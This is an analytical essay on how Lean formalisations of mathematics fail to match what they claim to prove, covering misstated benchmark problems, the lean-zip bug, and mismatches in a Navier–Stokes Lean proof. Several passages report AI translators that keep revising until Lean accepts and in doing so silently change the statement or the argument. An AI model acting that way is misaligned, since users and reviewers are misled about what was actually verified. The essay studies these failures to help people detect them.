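**Contradictory hypotheses.** Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem whose hypotheses can't all hold is easy to prove and applies to nothing. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark gives a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n sum to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version also allows n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the sum is empty and the hypothesis becomes 0 = 2⁰ = 1. No sequence satisfies this, and a prover can derive the conclusion, or its opposite, from 0 = 1.

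An earlier CombiBench statement had the same fault. It described an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N by requiring that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no word could meet the requirement.

Misplacing a quantifier can turn a false statement into a trivially true one. Gaps between consecutive primes can be as long as you like, so it is false that some number C is at least as large as every gap. But it is trivially true that for every gap there is a C at least as large, because C can be the gap itself. In Lean, the two statements differ only in whether `∃ C` comes before or after `∀ n`.

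A trivially true condition can also make the theorem containing it false. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from complex analysis. A function g has a logarithm on a region if and only if g is never zero there and turns every loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The model's Lean version required only that for every loop in the region there exists some loop that can shrink this way, without requiring g to produce that loop from the original one. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the second condition has no effect. The theorem then implies that every function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with zero removed.

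Operations in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean and Mathlib assign one where mathematicians would leave the result undefined.

| Expression | Ordinary mathematics | Lean with Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 5, in the natural numbers | −2, which isn't a natural number | 0 |
| x / 0, in the real numbers | Undefined | 0 |
| Square root of −1, in the real numbers | Undefined | 0 |
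| Inverse of a matrix that has none | Undefined | The zero matrix |

These conventions are consistent, and people who know them can work safely, but they can make a false claim provable. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, whereas in Lean x = 0 does. They can also make a true claim false. One FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set N of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 is (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version does the subtraction in the natural numbers:

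| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5, ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5, Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2. The correct answer, that M is contained in N, is therefore false, and N is contained in M instead.

A formal statement can also be sound but cover only part of the question. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires solvers to prove an inequality about triangles and to determine when equality holds. Several Lean versions contain only the inequality. Another competition problem defines a new operation, a \* b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and requires a proof that 2 \* 6 = 100. One Lean version leaves out the operation and requires only a proof of the arithmetic fact 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

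### How often models get the statement wrong

Zhang and colleagues asked several systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. The best-equipped system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could request a draft from a specialised translation model, search Mathlib and the web, and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, in 87.2% of cases, but only 57.7% also passed a test of faithfulness to the original statement.

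For that test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compared the sentence with the Lean statement and graded the match from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. To check this rule, three people independently graded 59 translations by a different system, Harmonic's Aristotle. The rule matched the majority's verdict on 54 of them (91.5%). The majority confirmed 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections, so it errs on the strict side. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of cases, so a judge could hardly agree with them much more closely. Two of the three reviewers also wrote the study.

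The same three people read all 67 of the GPT-5.2 agent's statements that compiled but failed the test, and judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. Another reviewer agreed with 67 of 70 acceptances. Based on both reviews, about 61% of the agent's 227 statements were faithful, slightly more than the rule accepted.

The experiment also shows where many of the wrong statements came from.

| Tools given to GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Passed the test | Compiled but failed it |
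|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| All tools | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Averaged over all combinations of the other tools, Lean's messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from statements that failed the test. A run ended as soon as Lean reported no error, and an agent can remove an error either by fixing the syntax or by changing the mathematics. Among agents that received the messages, 82.9% of runs that took one or two steps passed, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably also take more steps, so the repairs may not explain the whole drop.

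Newer models do much better. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements, with one attempt each and no tools. 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own single attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2, and classed only four as real errors.

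In that review, Claude Opus 5.5 judged some of its own translations, and the procedure had missed about one error in six when tested against human verdicts. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have trained on them. But Lean proofs support part of the result. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean verified a proof that the two were equivalent. GPT-5.2 had graded one pair of identical texts 10 and 2.

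A rejection therefore becomes weaker evidence of an error as translators improve, just as passing the tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct when most candidates are wrong. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are correct. If 1% are unfaithful, only 8% of the rejections are correct.

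Research mathematics is harder to formalize than textbook exercises because many of its definitions aren't in Mathlib. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, cite ShadowBench, a test on research-level statements in which 61.8% of the best agent's Lean versions compiled but only 11.2% matched the original in meaning. *AIPROVER* also notes that most models for this task train only on whether Lean accepts their output. Its own training scheme also scores meaning, giving an accepted proof of an entirely wrong statement 0.30 out of 1 and a proof of the right statement at least 0.90. This requires a trusted Lean version of each training theorem for comparison.

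### Misstated problems in benchmarks

Established benchmarks for provers also contain mistaken statements. MiniF2F, released in 2021 and widely used since, has 488 competition problems, each stated in words and in Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. The paper corrected over 300 Lean statements and reported that 16 problems had been impossible to prove as written.

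On miniF2F, the best translator from words into Lean had a reported accuracy of about 97%, and a prover called Kimina had a reported score of 70.8%, so together they should have solved about 69% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues compared the final theorems with the original questions and found that the pair, starting from the problems in words, solved 34.8%. The prover's score was too high because many Lean statements in the benchmark were easier than the originals, and the translators' scores were too high because language models had graded them too generously.

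*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, including ProofNet, and got 4,833 warnings. Warnings can be false alarms, but 398 of these came with a proof that something was wrong. Fewer than 398 problems are misstated, because some versions are copies of others and 199 of the proven faults are places where ProverBench declares a problem as an axiom. The count is cleaner for FormalMath's full release, which has 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems.

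An impossible formal statement lowers a prover's score and a weakened one raises it, so a benchmark with both faults could give a plausible average that doesn't measure the prover's ability well.

### "Solved" open problems

A mistake in the formal statement is harder to notice when the problem is open, because there is no known answer to compare with. The collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026) contains Lean versions of many of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn asked on the Lean community's chat forum whether Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 was a big deal (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within the hour that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

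The proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than Erdős had intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the claim follows from a known result, Brown's criterion, though nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the argument within hours. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the case as a faulty formalisation, but by Tao's account the fault was already in Erdős's wording, and an accurate formalisation would have reproduced it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also mention problem 480, where the Lean statement required m to be non-zero instead of n.

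Two correct Lean statements of the same answer can differ in strength. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. A Lean package on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, disproves this by showing that for every C, some arbitrarily large sets of points have more pairs. According to the package's description, another formal version of the problem requires a fixed increase in the exponent. That is a stronger result because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a fixed increase eventually exceeds it for any C. Proving either version would show that Erdős's conjecture is false.

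A benchmark can at least accept a disproof when a misstated conjecture is false. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model can solve a problem by proving either the Lean statement or its negation, so a false conjecture is still solvable. But if the statement is false only because it omits "nonempty", the model gets credit for noticing the empty set. A problem can also be labeled "open" when a solution already exists. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, discusses a project in which an AI system and then human experts examined 700 Erdős conjectures marked "open". The project produced 13 results, some of which were existing solutions the system had found in the literature.

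### Ways to check a statement

A reader matches each phrase of the theorem to the part of the Lean statement that expresses it, then checks each part of the Lean statement against the theorem.

| Phrase in the theorem | Part of the Lean statement |
|---|---|
| K is a set of real numbers | `K : Set ℝ` |
| K is nonempty | None |
| K is compact | `IsCompact K` |
| f is continuous on K | `ContinuousOn f K` |
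| f takes a largest value on K | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` |

The reader then matches each part of the Lean statement to a phrase in the question, which exposes hypotheses that a translator added to make the proof easier. This works well for short statements, but the reader has to know what Mathlib terms such as `IsCompact` mean and which conventions apply. When a translation of a textbook statement about groups of matrices did not account for Lean treating the zero matrix as its own inverse, three reviewers scored it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

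Lean can also hide a translator's typo from a reader, because by default it treats certain mistyped names as new variables instead of reporting an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this off so that the typo causes an error. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, prefers models that show their reasoning because it helps to see how they interpreted the question. Jones had seen models replace a problem with an easier one.

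One check is to translate the Lean statement back into words, usually with a second model, and have a reader or another model compare the result with the original question. Ospanov and colleagues tested a fully automatic version of this check on Lean statements produced by a translator called Herald. The automatic judge passed about 97% of them, but people who read the Lean accepted about 66%. When translating back, a model that recognises a famous theorem may well write the familiar version, including a condition that the Lean code lacks. A theorem name such as `extreme_value` makes this more likely, so it is sensible to remove names and comments first.

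A checker can test a formal statement by proving facts that should follow from it and trying to prove facts that shouldn't. The faulty extreme value theorem correctly implies that f(x) = x has a maximum between 0 and 1, but it also implies that the empty set has a member, which exposes the mistake. Test cases can also catch errors in the source. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40, because the source swapped x and u.

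*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates the idea. Its system writes consequences that the original sentence should have and conditions that should be enough to prove it, then uses Lean to test the formal statement against both. Both tests are needed because a statement that is too strong can pass the first, and one that is too weak can pass the second. The method detected 89.6% of altered statements with 3.0% false alarms, whereas a language model judge detected 63.3%. Mohammad and Sheikh built the test set themselves with deliberate alterations, such as swapped quantifiers, and a real translator's mistakes may be less clear-cut. The method also misses differences of convention that don't affect what Lean can prove.

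Trying to prove a statement's negation catches false statements, such as the one about 997 points. A related check tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses and catches the divisor problem, where n = 0 gives 0 = 1. Software can run both checks on thousands of statements without anyone reading them. Neither catches the prime-gap statement with its quantifiers swapped, which is true and has no contradictory hypotheses. Running a prover and studying the proofs it finds helps with that kind of mistake. The ProofNet review did this three times, alternating with manual reading, because a prover may exploit a flaw that readers have missed. A one-line proof of a supposedly difficult theorem is a good reason to reread the statement.

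One way to check a formalisation is to have two people translate the same sentence independently, then prove in Lean that each version implies the other. If Lean accepts the proof, a mistake by only one of them is unlikely. But any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, even if they mean different things. Given a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, Lean would accept a proof that it is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". Zhang and colleagues therefore counted an equivalence only if the proof of each direction used the statement it started from. Their software proved 113 of 183 such equivalences between accepted translations. It ran out of attempts on the other 70, so those pairs may still be equivalent.

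Two translations can also share a mistake. One textbook exercise in the study puts a condition on the wrong one of two spaces. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both copied the error and wrote essentially the same Lean statement, so an equivalence check would not have caught it.

**Reusing a library definition.** Many theorems have been proved about Mathlib's definition of compactness, so a serious error in it would probably have been noticed. A definition written for a single problem hasn't been tested this way. Ideally, then, a statement consists almost entirely of Mathlib's own terms, as the formal Riemann Hypothesis does. But a well-tested definition can still be the wrong one for the sentence being translated. Mathlib's `HasSum` requires a series of real numbers to have the same total in whatever order you add the terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.693 in the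 usual order, but rearranging it can give any total, so `HasSum` doesn't hold for it. One of Aristotle's translations used `HasSum` where the textbook required only ordinary convergence, so the theorem covered fewer series. Both model judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation.

### A verified program that still crashed

A proof about software depends on its specification in the same way. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original data. On its own, this theorem would hold for a program that "compressed" a file by leaving it unchanged. It also covers decompression only for files that lean-zip's own compressor produces, not the other files an attacker would send.

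*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack the program over a weekend. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of deliberately odd inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code.

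This is a good result, though it doesn't isolate the benefit of the proofs. Lean, like many modern languages, prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. The fuzzers also mostly looked for crashes, so they provided little evidence about whether the output was right, which is what the round-trip theorem covers.

The fuzzers did crash the program through its code for opening ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. A ZIP file's header records the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks the number first. The proofs could have covered this case if somebody had written a theorem about malicious headers.

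The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as allocating memory. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24, and the computer holds this total in 64 bits. If the size given in a file is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the total is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23. The program then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into a 23-byte space, overwriting the memory beyond it. No theorem about lean-zip could have prevented this, because the proofs assume that the runtime works. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

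## How far can formal checking catch errors in reasoning written in words?

Formal checking catches a mistake in a written argument only if the formal translation keeps the mistake. A language model that revises its translation until a checker accepts it may correct the mistake, and the user then gets a valid proof of a different argument from the original.

Models write mostly prose, so developers have tried two ways to apply formal checking to it. In the first, a model translates the whole problem into a formal language and a solver finds the answer. In the second, the model answers in words, then software translates the answer, or each of its steps, into a formal language and tries to prove the translation.

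### Letting a solver do the reasoning

Suppose a puzzle gives three facts about coats and asks whether Ana's coat is in the sale. In the formulas below, ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every coat in the sale is waterproof. | ∀x (Sale(x) → Waterproof(x)) |
| No waterproof coat is machine-washable. | ∀x (Waterproof(x) → ¬Washable(x)) |
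| Ana's coat is machine-washable. | Washable(ana) |
| Is Ana's coat in the sale? | Sale(ana)? |

The solver assumes Sale(ana) and derives that the coat is waterproof and therefore not washable, which contradicts the third fact, so the answer is no. Once the formulas are right, the solver can't skip a step or drop a "not".

This design fails at the translation step. If the third sentence were "Ana's coat has been through the washing machine fifty times and looks new", a person would conclude that the coat is washable. A literal translator might write Washed(ana, 50). With no rule linking that to Washable, the solver would return "unknown".

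*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues), one of three systems that established the approach in 2023, had GPT-4 translate puzzles into formulas for a solver suited to each type. It scored 78.9% on FOLIO, a set of logic questions written by people, against 70.6% for GPT-4 reasoning in words. On puzzles from the American law school admission test, it scored 43.0% against 35.1%. Even after GPT-4 had used the solver's error messages to repair its formulas, about 14% of the FOLIO translations and 60% of the law school ones would not run, and the system fell back on an answer in words. Among the FOLIO translations that did run, about one in five led to a wrong answer with no error message.

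*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues) applied the idea to school maths. The model writes down conditions, such as p − 0.2 × p = 80 for the coat problem, and the solver works out p. This approach beat having the model write a program by 23% on a harder subset of problems. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues) found that a theorem prover raised GPT-4's score by 26 points on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles generated from rules. On FOLIO, GPT-4 did about as well without the prover as with it, but the two methods made different mistakes.

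Models have since become much less likely to fail to produce a runnable translation, at least for single statements. In the October 2026 test described in the last section, about 95% of the strongest models' Lean versions of textbook statements compiled. Those models also reason better in words, so the 2023 gains probably overstate what a logic solver would add for them, except on puzzles that require a long search, such as those in *MathConstraint*.

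A solver's answer replaces the model's reasoning rather than checking it, so any explanation the model also writes in words is untested.

### Checking the answer, or each step

In *Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote many solutions to a problem in words, then translated the problem and each solution into the formal language of the proof assistant Isabelle. The system discarded solutions whose translations Isabelle couldn't prove. On GSM8K, choosing among the remaining solutions beat taking the most common answer overall by more than 12%.

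Formal checking can filter out wrong answers when the model translates the problem into formal terms better than it solves it. Asked for the original price of a coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount, a model might answer $96 but still translate the problem as p − 0.2 × p = 80, which rules out 96. If it translates the problem as p = 80 × 1.2, the checker will accept a proof that the answer is 96.

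Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning untested. For that, a translator has to split the argument into separate claims. An example from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, shows how much depends on the split. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof runs like this:

| Line of the proof | Correct? | Test at x = 0 |
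|---|---|---|
| The roots are −1, twice, and 1, once | No, it is the other way round | |
| So x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² | No | The left side is 1 and the right side is −1 |
| Both factors are at least zero when x ≥ −1 | No | x − 1 is −1 |
| So x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 | Yes | 1 ≥ 0 |

Three of the proof's four lines are false, but its conclusion is true. A checker that translates every line will stop at the first false one, but one that translates only the conclusion and uses a prover to derive it independently will approve the original proof.

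### The translator that fixes the mistake

Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct Lean proof, for which it had worked out the right factors. A proof along those lines might be:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
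  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The line beginning `have h` states the factorisation, and `ring` is a tactic that proves algebraic identities. The square is now on x − 1, so the first factor can't be negative, and x + 1 can't be negative because x is at least −1. Moving the square back to x + 1, as in the faulty proof, would make `ring` fail, which would show the user the error.

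The repair is predictable from how these systems work. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which the model revises its Lean proof, using the written one as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Lean won't accept a proof of a false claim (leaving aside kernel bugs), so if the written proof contains one, no faithful translation can pass. The loop can then succeed only by producing an unfaithful translation, which a model that is better at mathematics will find sooner.

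Translators also change correct arguments. Another theorem in the paper is that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The written proof first changes to coordinates in which A is diagonal. ChatGPT's Lean version skipped that step and used symmetry directly, since symmetry makes each product of an entry with its mirror image a square. This does no harm if the user wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't help a student who wants to know whether the change of coordinates was legitimate.

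### Keeping the mistake in

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for students. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models resolve vague references, split the text into the smallest self-contained statements and write each one in Lean. The student sees the results beside the original lines. An assumption such as "let x ≥ −1" is always green, because assumptions need no proof. A claim is green if Lean verifies it and yellow, with an explanation, if verification fails.

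Guo and colleagues treat silent repair as a separate design problem, because it would stop students from seeing whether the system had understood and verified their reasoning. Clicking on a line opens a panel that shows, in ordinary words, how the system interpreted it. A student who wrote (x − 1)(x + 1)² and sees (x − 1)²(x + 1) in the panel can tell that something has changed. But the student has to look, and the words in the panel are themselves a model's translation of the Lean code.

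Experts who compared the students' steps with the system's handling of them found it unfaithful for 3.5% of steps overall. The rate was 1.7% for correct steps (18 of 1,038) and 18.8% for incorrect ones (22 of 117), so the system was least reliable on the steps a student most needs it to get right. The loop would produce this pattern, since Lean can verify a faithful translation of a correct step but not of an incorrect one.

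How much a green mark can be trusted depends on how many steps are wrong to begin with, as with a program that passes its tests. If the 22 wrong steps the system missed and every correct step were marked green, about 2% of the green steps would be wrong. If half of a weaker student's steps were wrong and the system again missed 18.8% of the wrong ones, about 16% of the green steps would be wrong.

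As with misstated theorems, a checker can also try to prove the opposite of a step. In the polynomial example one number is enough:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

Kevin Buzzard describes a research-level case in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In July 2026 he had two AI models write an exposition of a topic he needed for his formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he passed it to Logos, a company testing a formalisation tool. Logos reported that one claim was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. Buzzard found that the exposition had described a standard construction wrongly, a mistake he had missed when he read it himself.

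He points out that a counterexample is a much more powerful response than "I don't quite follow this argument". It is also easier to act on, because a person can check whether the original sentence fails for that counterexample.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had found a flow that does reach infinite speed, in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a Lean formalisation. An unreleased internal model found the argument after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then wrote and verified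 the Lean version in 17 hours.

The written proof runs to 166 pages, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that it "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. That confidence may not extend to the written proof, because on 6 October Bastounis and colleagues reported two places where it differs from the Lean code.

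The first difference between the paper and the Lean version is in Lemma 8.6. Given a function F on a two-dimensional surface, the lemma takes the function whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, and bounds the size of its first m derivatives. The bound depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper, and on the first m + 5 in the closest Lean theorem.

The paper's reasoning is short enough to follow. Break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers, and let K be 1 plus the length of the pair, so that fast waves have a large K. Ignoring constants:

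- Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of K.
- Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by up to Kᵐ.
- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each of its waves is no larger than 1/Kᵐ⁺⁴.

Multiplying these gives K × Kᵐ / Kᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/K³. The number of waves with K near any value r is roughly proportional to r, so the total is like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite. With m + 3 derivatives, it would be like the sum of 1/r, which grows without limit. This method therefore needs at least four extra derivatives. The Lean proof instead adds up terms like 1/K⁴, which shrink faster than necessary and require a fifth derivative.

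Lean's version of the estimate is weaker because it needs more information about F, so Lean has not verified the lemma as the paper states it. But the calculation above suggests that the paper's four is right. The later steps of the Lean proof use the weaker estimate, and Lean accepted them, so five must be enough for the final theorem. Someone formalising the proof by hand might well have settled for the weaker estimate too.

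The second mismatch is more fundamental and involves a different line of argument. In one step, the proof has to show that two solutions of the same equations are identical. It takes their difference, w, reduces it gradually to zero beyond a distance R, and bounds the effect of the pressure near the edge.

| | Paper | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound depends on, apart from R | The size of w | The size of w and how sharply w varies |
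| When it holds | At almost every time | At every time |
| Main tool | A published theorem, which the paper cites | A simpler relative of that theorem, plus an inequality that costs one derivative |

Neither bound can replace the other, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two hard to compare because the paper's other inequalities don't remove the extra quantity from the Lean version. The translator may have chosen its route because the simpler theorem is much easier to prove from scratch, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Lean has therefore verified a different argument from the paper's for this step.

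The team used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, and the model spent about three minutes on each of these two. The team's prompts began by saying it was concerned that the translation was unfaithful, which can bias a model toward agreeing. That matters little here because the team printed the equations beside the Lean code in the paper and worked through both by hand. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking.

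### What the mismatch does and doesn't put in doubt

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written one is correct, and that the written proof should go through the same peer review as any other. Hansen told the Hindustan Times for *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* that he thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and the article says the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal.

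According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. It told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two different proofs. This is compatible with the criticism, because Lean would then have checked one proof while people are trying to learn from the other.

Part of the disagreement is over what OpenAI promised. The code's accompanying page describes it as Lean formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. The code matches that description if "results" means the main theorem, but not if it includes the lemmas, since at least two are missing in the form the paper gives them. The published evidence is two worked examples from a long paper, and one of them is close to harmless. Bastounis and colleagues also predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they have made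 only a preliminary examination of it.

The polynomial example shows how little we can learn about a written argument from a Lean proof of its conclusion. Three of the argument's four lines were false, even though the conclusion was true and Lean had verified it. The written argument in the Navier–Stokes paper is surely better than that, but the Lean proof alone can't establish how much better.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and the construction that two further papers used. OpenAI revised another 14. It had warned that some results had no Lean version and that unverified ones might contain errors. Lean would reject a faithful translation at the wrong sign. But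 if the theorem still holds with the sign corrected, a model that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it could change a minus to a plus without mentioning it, leaving the error in the manuscript.

Translating every definition, lemma and step in a text, and confirming that each translation matches the original, would close this gap, but nobody has yet done it reliably on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 verified declarations. The project checked faithfulness mainly with other models. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader on the Lean community's forum who wrote that Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, and that he couldn't find a single accurate one.

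### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the difficulty is fundamental, and that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. Their argument starts from a definition that may not define anything.

Suppose n* is defined as the smallest number n for which a given equation involving n has no solution in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and r = 1/(n* + 1). A written argument then includes the step (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial algebra if r exists, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for at least one n.

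| Equation | Smallest n without a solution | r | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² = n | 2 | 1/3 | Both sides are 16/9 |
| x + y = n | None, since x = n, y = 0 always works | Undefined | About nothing |

A translator can still produce a Lean proof for the second equation. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, a convention like the one that makes 3 − 5 equal 0. This makes n* equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so Lean confirms that both sides are 4 and accepts the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues must count this as a mistranslation, because the original sentence refers to a number that doesn't exist and a faithful translator would have declined to translate it.

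To decline only when it should, the translator would have to determine whether n* exists, that is, whether the equation has no whole-number solution for some n. This is harder than deciding whether a single polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no program can do for every equation and which is as hard as the halting problem. Suppose a device could answer every halting question correctly. The translator could use it to check, for each n in turn, whether a search for solutions would ever stop. If some n has no solution, the translator would eventually reach it and establish that n* exists. If every n has a solution, the checks would never end, so they would never rule out an exception. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method can always settle the question even with such a device, once the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides n. More complicated definitions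 of the same kind can reach any level of the standard scale of unsolvable problems, which is the basis for their informal statement that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

The proof by Bastounis and colleagues is sound as far as I can judge, but it is easy to overlook that it concerns a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. The proof does not apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator would have to admit ignorance in many cases.

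It is also debatable whether the example is about translation at all. Everyone agrees on what the sentence about n* means, but not whether such a number exists, which a proof would normally settle. Mathlib has another function for the smallest number with a given property, `Nat.find`, which can't be used without a proof that such a number exists. A translator that used it would have preserved the meaning and exposed the hidden assumption as a missing proof. No one would have been misled, though someone would still have to supply the proof, and for some equations nobody could.

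Like the undecidability of the halting problem, the theorem rules out a single method that is right about every case in an infinite family. It doesn't limit what people or programs can establish about a particular case, as the second row of the table shows. It also doesn't indicate how often such definitions occur. An author who writes "the smallest n such that" has usually just shown that such an n exists.

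The mistranslations people have found are more ordinary. Both Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because the only test was whether Lean accepted the final theorem. Neither involves a number that might not exist, and neither required solving an unsolvable problem to detect. A reader who compares the lemma with the Lean code can see a 4 in one and a 5 in the other.

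## How were the 2026 Lean proofs of famous problems accepted?

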